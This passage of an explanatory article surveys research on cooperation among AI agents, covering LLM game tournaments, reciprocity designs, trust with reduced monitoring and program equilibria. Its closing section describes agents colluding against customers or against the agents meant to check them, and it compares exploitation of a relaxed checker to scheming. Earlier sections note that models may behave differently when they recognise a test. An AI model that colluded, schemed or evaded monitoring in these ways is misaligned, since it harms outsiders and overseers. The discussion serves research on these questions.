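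In the longer games, both models nearly always kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in how they responded to being exploited. When w was 0.9, GPT-4o mini cooperated after being exploited 16 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 percent. GPT-4o mini ended with 3 agents and Gemini with 2. A program designed to infer its partner's strategy grew from 2 agents to 7.

A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and left out most of the classical strategies. Claude cooperated again 63 percent of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Each model started with 4 agents. Gemini finished with 6, Claude with 5 and GPT-4o mini with 3.

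Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two agents could easily be luck. The collapse in the shortest games is much stronger evidence. It shows that one model changed its opening move when the future mattered less, and that the other did much worse because it did not.

### Giving to strangers

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied strangers who never meet twice, a case that neither kind of test covers. Their 12 agents took turns donating part of their resources to a new partner, who received twice the amount. A donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what that recipient's partner had given before that, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the cycle continued for 10 generations.

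The models differed in all three respects:

- **Cooperating first:** In the examples published, a first-generation strategy by Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened by giving 40 percent of its resources, and a tenth-generation one gave 62 percent. GPT-4o's opening gift fell from 20 to 6 percent.
- **Returning cooperation:** Both models wrote strategies that gave more to generous recipients. Claude's grew more elaborate and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24 percent.
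- **Surviving opportunists:** In Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations. In GPT-4o's best run, this happened in only two.

Average wealth rose across generations for Claude, barely changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o. But two of Claude's five runs also failed. First-generation agents gave 44 and 47 percent on average in those runs, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful ones. This suggests that a run needs a minimum level of initial generosity to succeed, like the threshold that discriminators have to pass, though five runs are too few to estimate that level.

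Selection may not explain all of the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so Claude may tend to write generous strategies. To separate this tendency from selection, researchers need a control without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues included one in their market by removing agents at random, and accuracy still went from 38 to 67 percent. Without the control, that change would have looked like an effect of selection, but with only ten runs it could have been chance.

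### Selfishness in larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 4 or 64 agents instead of pairs. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that put either the group or the agent itself first. In a simulated population of 512 users, those with lower payoffs tended to copy the model and attitude of those with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and everyone ended up with low payoffs.

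One of their games shows a likely reason. Each player can pay 1 into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 of the 1 he paid in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. He might still gain if his contribution led others to contribute later, but players see only how many people contributed in the previous round, and one contribution is much less noticeable among 64 players than among 4. Players also can't withhold help from a free-rider without withholding it from everyone else.

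In pairs, a reciprocator can make its cooperation depend on what its partner did. The success of cooperative strategies in the two-player tests is therefore weak evidence of how they would do among agents who share a resource anonymously.

### Are these the models' own dispositions?

In the tests with written strategies, the prompt told the model which attitude to adopt. A takeover by cooperative agents therefore shows that this instruction worked better than the others, not that the model would have cooperated without it. The form of the prompt also affected the results. When Zúñiga Bolívar replaced the description of the game with a story, the share of takeovers by aggressive agents rose from 2 to 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the share rose from 2 to 23 percent. Both changes are larger than any difference between models in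 the "equal start" column of the table. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which had models choose moves against classical strategies, also found that the prompt heavily influenced play.

Each model's cooperative strategies also competed against aggressive strategies written by the same model. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated in 63 percent of rounds with cooperative partners. If a model's aggressive strategies rarely take over, the reason could therefore be that its cooperative strategies are robust or that its aggressive ones are ineffective. A fair comparison of the cooperative strategies would require testing them all against the same aggressive ones.

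*Not a Monolith* concludes that the company that develops a model determines its cooperative disposition. The evidence is thin, because the study included only one model from each company, and Google's two models in the earlier study differed more than most pairs from different companies. The 500 runs per condition also reused the same 75 strategies, so they measure chance variation in the evolutionary process precisely, but not how much the result would change if the model wrote another 75.

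The results are also hard to interpret because the prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games, and a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of tit-for-tat. Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive partners in an average of exactly one round out of 1,000, and the payoffs were those of tit-for-tat against constant defection. When the same Moran process starts with 8 constant defectors and 4 tit-for-tat players, defection takes over about 20 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for Qwen's strategies. With 4 defectors and 8 tit-for-tat players, both figures are 1 percent. The simulation therefore mainly shows that Qwen associates "cooperative" and "aggressive" with textbook strategies, since the rest follows from arithmetic known since the 1980s.

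The noisy games are more informative because their outcome is harder to predict from standard theory. Tit-for-tat would have lost to constant defection in 17 percent of runs from an equal start and 54 percent from an aggressive majority. Qwen's cooperative strategies lost in 44 percent and 77 percent of runs from the same starting points. Either they handled mistakes worse than tit-for-tat, or the aggressive strategies were more effective than constant defection.

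Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because no literature describes matches between these models and nobody could know when a match would end. They also point out that the models often mentioned the time horizon when explaining their moves, so the models probably weren't reciting a fixed sequence. But textbooks teach that people should defect when the future matters little, and a model can apply a remembered principle to a new opponent. Whether the principle is remembered may not matter to an operator, since an agent that reliably applies it still has the disposition. It does matter if the agent fails to recognise the same problem in an unfamiliar form.

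A fixed model may also respond to a change differently from a population under selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the two as stakes rise. Higher stakes strengthen selection, which helps constant defectors spread in small populations. But across the five language models tested, play that resembled constant defection became less common. The paper calls this contrast descriptive because the models were not evolving. Still, the contrast means that we can't use today's agents' reactions to high stakes to tell which agents will remain after operators copy the winners.

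### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model may share no history, but they usually behave alike, so they are not strangers in the way two travellers are. In most of these experiments, every agent in a population ran on the same model, so selection could act only on differences in prompts or strategies. The results therefore don't show whether one company's agents would survive among another's. The exceptions are Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, which always included models from at least two companies, and the population of users in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues.

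A company that runs many copies of an agent can also gain by making them cooperate, because the copies sometimes meet each other. Suppose agents meet at random and play the one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and one company's copies make up a share s of all agents. If the company switches all its copies from defecting to cooperating, each copy loses 1 per meeting and gains 3 whenever it meets another copy. The company's agents gain on average if s is above 1/3, which is again c/b.

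But selection still favors defection. A rival's defecting agents receive the same help without giving any, so they still earn 1 more per meeting than the company's own. If users switch to whichever agent earns more, the company loses its share of the market, even though its agents earn more than they did when they defected. A single user would also gain by telling his own copy to defect.

### Testing properties instead of games

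The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, argues against relying on more tests of this kind. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives four reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much to predict behaviour in real settings, while in complicated ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
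- Models respond strongly to how a problem is framed, and they have probably met the classic games in training.
- Models may not pursue goals competently enough for "cooperation" to reflect any strategy, so a good result can be falsely reassuring.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

The results above support the second reason most clearly. GPT-4o mini illustrates the third, since it kept cooperating to build trust even after mentioning that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending. But Tilli's evidence that models lack strategic skill comes from 2024, and this objection will weaken as models improve. The fourth reason may then matter more, because a more capable model is more likely to notice that it is being tested.

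Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure how strongly a given agent has it. They could test one property in many settings, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording or reasoning ability. Some tests could also be harder to recognize as tests.

The proposed list covers motives, understanding of other agents, communication, norms and strategy. Several of its properties correspond closely to parts of Hobbes's problem. An agent's assumptions about unknown partners affect whether it cooperates first. Its trustworthiness is whether it keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and its exploitability is how easily others can take advantage of it. The list also includes spite and skill at deception, since Tilli does not claim that every property on it is desirable.

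To predict which agents will spread, researchers would need a model of the population as well as a list of the agents' properties. In Gauthier's argument, the same constrained maximiser prospers when half the population is like him and fails when hardly anyone is. Tilli accepts that simulations can help here by testing whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes researchers predicted.

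Simple games are still a good way to measure how one condition at a time affects an agent's conduct. An experimenter can change only the chance of another round and see whether the agent's first move changes, or change only the partner's last move and see whether the agent copies it. Companies can repeat the same test on each new version of a model. When an agent's strategy is a piece of code, as in the studies by Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar, the operator can test it against opportunists before using it, and the code will follow the same rules afterwards.

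## Can AI agents be designed to cooperate first without being exploited?

An operator can write an agent's rules so that it cooperates with strangers, but this gives the agent no assurance that they will cooperate in return. Designers have tried to provide that assurance by having the agent infer what its partner values, check what its partner does, or read its partner's code.

### Inferring what a partner values

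Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. It adds each other player's payoff to its own, weighted by the probability that the player is also a Reciprocator. In the donation game, giving costs the agent 1 and brings its partner 3, so if that probability is B, giving is worth 3B − 1 to the agent. It therefore gives when B is above 1/3, which is again the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b.

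B starts at 0.5, so a Reciprocator cooperates with strangers. It then updates B after each move using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose the partner could also be selfish (never gives) or altruistic (always gives), with a probability of 0.25 each, and that 5 percent of moves are the opposite of what the player intended. If the partner refuses to give, the agent multiplies each type's starting probability by how likely that type was to refuse:

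- selfish: 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375
- Reciprocator: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- altruist: 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125

These add up to 0.275, so B falls to 0.025/0.275, or 9 percent, and the agent stops giving. If the partner had given, B would have risen to 66 percent.

How a refusal changes B depends on whether the partner had a reason to refuse. Suppose Bob and Alice are both Reciprocators, and Bob moves first but refuses by accident. Alice's B for Bob falls to 9 percent, so she refuses too. But a Reciprocator would also refuse in her position, so Bob's B for her rises to 66 percent and he gives on his next turn. This brings Alice's B for him back to 50 percent, and cooperation resumes. Contrite tit-for-tat repairs mistakes in much the same way, but here the repair follows from the inference without a separate rule.

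If Alice had given despite Bob's refusal, he would have judged her 86 percent likely to be an altruist and stopped helping her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a parochial cooperator because it values only the welfare of its own type. This hurts altruists, but it makes it harder for unconditional cooperators to spread and attract defectors.

The researchers first tested Reciprocators against selfish and altruistic players in populations of 10, using games with randomly generated options and payoffs. Reciprocators were the most common type if each pair played at least three games; otherwise, selfish players were. With nine games per pair, Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves went wrong.

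Reciprocators also succeeded when no two players met twice, if others saw enough of the exchanges. But selfish players won when observers misperceived at least 7.5 percent of moves, because players then disagreed about who deserved help.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against strategies including constant defection, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and an extortion strategy. Without the Reciprocator, constant defection was the most common strategy unless mistakes were rare and cooperation was very valuable. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common strategy for nearly all the combinations tested. The older cooperative strategies failed when more than 10 percent of moves were mistakes, while the Reciprocator could tolerate two to three times as many.

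Inference can limit the agent's losses once it has started cooperating, but the agent starts only because its designers set its initial B to an optimistic 0.5 to encourage early cooperation. They report that their results don't depend on the exact value, but with the payoffs used here, any value below 1/3 would stop the agent from cooperating first. If the agent knew that Reciprocators were rare, it would wait, like Hobbes's reasonable man.

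The agent can also meet opportunists that its designers didn't think of. Suppose it considers only the three types above, and its partner alternates between giving and refusing. Each refusal cancels the evidence from the favour before it, so B moves between 50 and 66 percent and the agent always gives. With w = 0.9, the partner earns 24.7, compared with 20 for honest cooperation. In the competitions, the Reciprocator's initial list of possible types included every strategy entered, so it was never tested against an unfamiliar one.

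According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Julian García and Arne Traulsen discuss a related concern about models of cooperation in general, which is how each field's habits in choosing which strategies to include influence the results.

### Checking a trusted partner less often

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but an opportunist only has to adopt it until its partner trusts it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes such opportunists in a model where finding out what a partner did takes time or effort. For example, a buyer may need an expert to tell whether goods are genuine.

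In this model, trust means reduced monitoring. A trusting agent starts with tit-for-tat and checks every move. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, which is three in most of the simulations, the agent checks only one round in four, chosen at random, and cooperates without checking in the others. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat and checks every move from then on.

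With w = 0.9, the donation game lasts ten rounds on average. Suppose each check lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, a quarter of what they earn from a round of mutual cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players check every round and earn an average of 15 each instead of 20. Two trusting players check about 4.5 times each and earn 17.7.

Trusting a partner enough to stop checking its moves helps much less when cooperation is just beginning, because an agent never stops checking a partner that always defects, and loses 6 on average against it. If checking doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, tit-for-tat must make up 5.6 percent of the population to spread among defectors. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.5, tit-for-tat must make up 33 percent, and the trusting strategy must still make up 29 percent.

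The opportunist in Perret and colleagues' model cooperates until its partner trusts it, then always defects. With these payoffs, it earns about 10.8 from a trusting agent, well below the 17.7 that trusting agents earn from each other. Exploitation would still earn less than cooperating even if the agent checked only 6 percent of later rounds. A longer trial period would not deter the opportunist, because both sides already cooperate during the trial and the opportunist gives up nothing by waiting. Random checks won't deter it either if it can return under a new name whenever its partner catches it.

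In Perret and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common when checking moderately reduced an agent's payoff, even with these opportunists present. Defectors were the most common when checking greatly reduced it. Trusting agents also don't see most accidental defections, so adding the trust strategies increased cooperation most when 2 to 3 percent of moves were mistakes. When trusting agents checked only one round in 25, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell.

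These simulations held the frequency of checking constant. If it could evolve, agents surrounded by honest partners would do better by checking less, so checking would decline until opportunists could profit again. The designer of an AI agent can fix the frequency in its code, but users may still prefer a competitor's agent that saves money by checking less.

### Reading a partner's code

If two agents can read each other's code before they act, neither has to rely on past behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a game in which Alice and Bob each submit a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other. Suppose both submit this one:

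1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and Alice and Bob earn 2 each with the payoffs used here. If Alice submits any other program, Bob's program defects and she earns at most 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so this is a *program equilibrium*.

Like Robson's secret handshake, this program can spread through a population of defectors after starting as a tiny share of it. Unlike with the handshake, a mimic can't copy the sign without copying the behaviour, because the sign is the program's code and any program that acts differently has different code.

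This approach works only if the two programs match exactly. If Bob's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that could both gain by giving to a shared cause instead of their own local ones. If AI systems manage the funds, each may need code for its own fund's work, which would keep the programs from being identical.

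A sturdier program by Oesterheld cooperates immediately with a probability of 1 percent. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. The chain ends when one of them cooperates without running the other, which takes about 100 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation.

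If the other program cooperates with probability y, its owner earns 3(0.01 + 0.99y) − y, or 0.03 + 1.97y. This is highest when y is 1, so the best response is always to cooperate. Against a constant defector, Oesterheld's program loses only 0.01 on average. It can spread among defectors once it makes up about 0.5 percent of the population, even though nobody meets twice. Like tit-for-tat, it reciprocates, but it tests the partner by running its code instead of risking a real favour. Some other programs cooperate only if they can prove from the partner's code that it will cooperate too.

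All these programs rely on seeing the code that will make the decision. An opportunist could show one program and run another, so the agents need a trusted way to verify what is running. It is also hard to predict what a large language model will do from the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a copy may not show this either, since the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

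### Agents that account for each other's learning

Many AI agents adjust their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) note in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that the replicator dynamics can also describe this process, with the probabilities of an agent's actions replacing the shares of types in a population. Two agents that learn separately in the one-shot donation game will therefore usually end up defecting, for the same reason that cooperators die out under random matching.

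An agent may do better if it accounts for how its actions affect what its partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches. In one, the agent's learning rule includes a prediction of how the partner will update. In the other, the agent learns, over many of its partner's updates, which actions influence the partner for the better.

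*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that shows how opponent shaping can lead to reciprocity. The formula adds a term to the usual measure of how good an action was. This term favours actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if it has been doing worse. In the first round the term is zero because there is no past to respond to, so the agent cooperates first only if it has learned that doing so brings higher rewards later.

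In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents could learn to cooperate without a special rule of this kind. They trained neural networks on repeated prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. In half the games, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a random fixed strategy, which set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

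The agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them what kind of partner they faced, or trained them only against other learners, they ended up defecting. Further experiments suggested how the variety of partners led to cooperation:

- **Adapting:** Agents trained against random strategies learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and respond in the most profitable way.
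- **Extorting:** A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperation that mainly benefited the new agent.
- **Cooperating:** When two of the new agents trained against each other, each made it profitable for the other to cooperate more, and both gradually did.

Two extortioners with fixed strategies end up defecting against each other, but learning agents change their behaviour to earn more, so mutual extortion can lead them to cooperate.

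The second of these experiments also shows that an agent that adapts well to its partner is vulnerable to another agent trained specifically to exploit it. If a company releases a model and stops updating it, opportunists could practise against the model and learn to exploit it in the same way.

It is also unclear whether more capable agents would learn the same thing. Every game ended after exactly 100 rounds, which in theory should unravel cooperation from the last round backwards. Weis and colleagues say their small networks behaved roughly as if the games had no fixed end, but a more capable agent might discover that it scores higher by defecting in the last round.

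An agent can also influence a learning partner by making their interests coincide. Tit-for-tat does this by keeping the two players' totals close together, so over a long game a partner can increase its own total substantially only by increasing both. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, study this kind of influence in games where the situation can change as the agents act. With a suitable strategy, one agent can give a self-interested partner a reason to choose what is best and fair for both. McAvoy and colleagues say this can also protect the first agent from exploitation.

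### Electing a sovereign

Hobbes's solution was to change everyone's incentives by creating a sovereign. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) tested a version of this with four learning agents on a grid of 16 squares. Each turn, an agent earned 1 point for every square it held. An agent that invaded another's territory gained 10 points, and the agent it invaded lost 25.

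After each agent had taken a turn, all four voted on whether to submit to a sovereign. If at least three voted in favour, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote, and each received a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted in favour lost 10 points. Agents that had these rules and also learned from one another's experience almost stopped invading each other within 250,000 steps. Ordinary learning agents improved only slowly and unreliably.

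Voting for a sovereign is a risky first move. An agent that votes against receives the bonus anyway if the other three vote in favour, and avoids the fine if the vote fails. Its vote matters only when exactly two others vote in favour. Long's agents overcame this problem partly because, after a successful vote, those who had voted against updated their behaviour as if they had voted in favour, and so learned that submission was beneficial without having taken the risk.

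The experiment is therefore weak evidence that self-interested agents would create a sovereign on their own. Long ran each comparison only three times, and the ordinary agents could not learn from the sovereign's bonus. The sovereign was also part of the game from the start, always kept its promises and paid bonuses that nobody had to fund. Barfuss and colleagues point out that for some problems, such as protecting the climate, no outside authority has enough power to enforce cooperation.

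### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between agents can harm people who aren't part of it. Two pricing programs that both keep prices high, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. In the donation game, each favour raises the two players' combined payoff by 2, so if it also lowers outsiders' combined payoff by more than 2, everyone taken together would be better off if the players defected. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept this objection and add that some approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems competing with each other.

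The designs above could also make harmful cooperation easier. A Reciprocator gives little weight to anyone it judges to be a different type, which could include most people. Programs that recognise their own code help only each other. Trust is especially risky when one agent's job is to check another, because the other agent can exploit a checker that relaxes after a period of good behaviour. Perret and colleagues compare their trust-building opportunist to *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they stop.

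Companies that want agents to compete or check each other can use the same theory to discourage cooperation. They could change the pairs often enough to keep the continuation probability below 1/3, hide the agents' identities and past conduct, and prevent them from reading each other's code. These measures work less well when the agents are copies of one model. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, an agent that knows its partner is a copy may reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate even if they never meet again. Using different models for the two roles would weaken that reasoning.

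Preventing agents from recognising each other or checking a partner's past behaviour makes it harder for them to collude, but also harder for them to tell an honest trading partner from a cheat.
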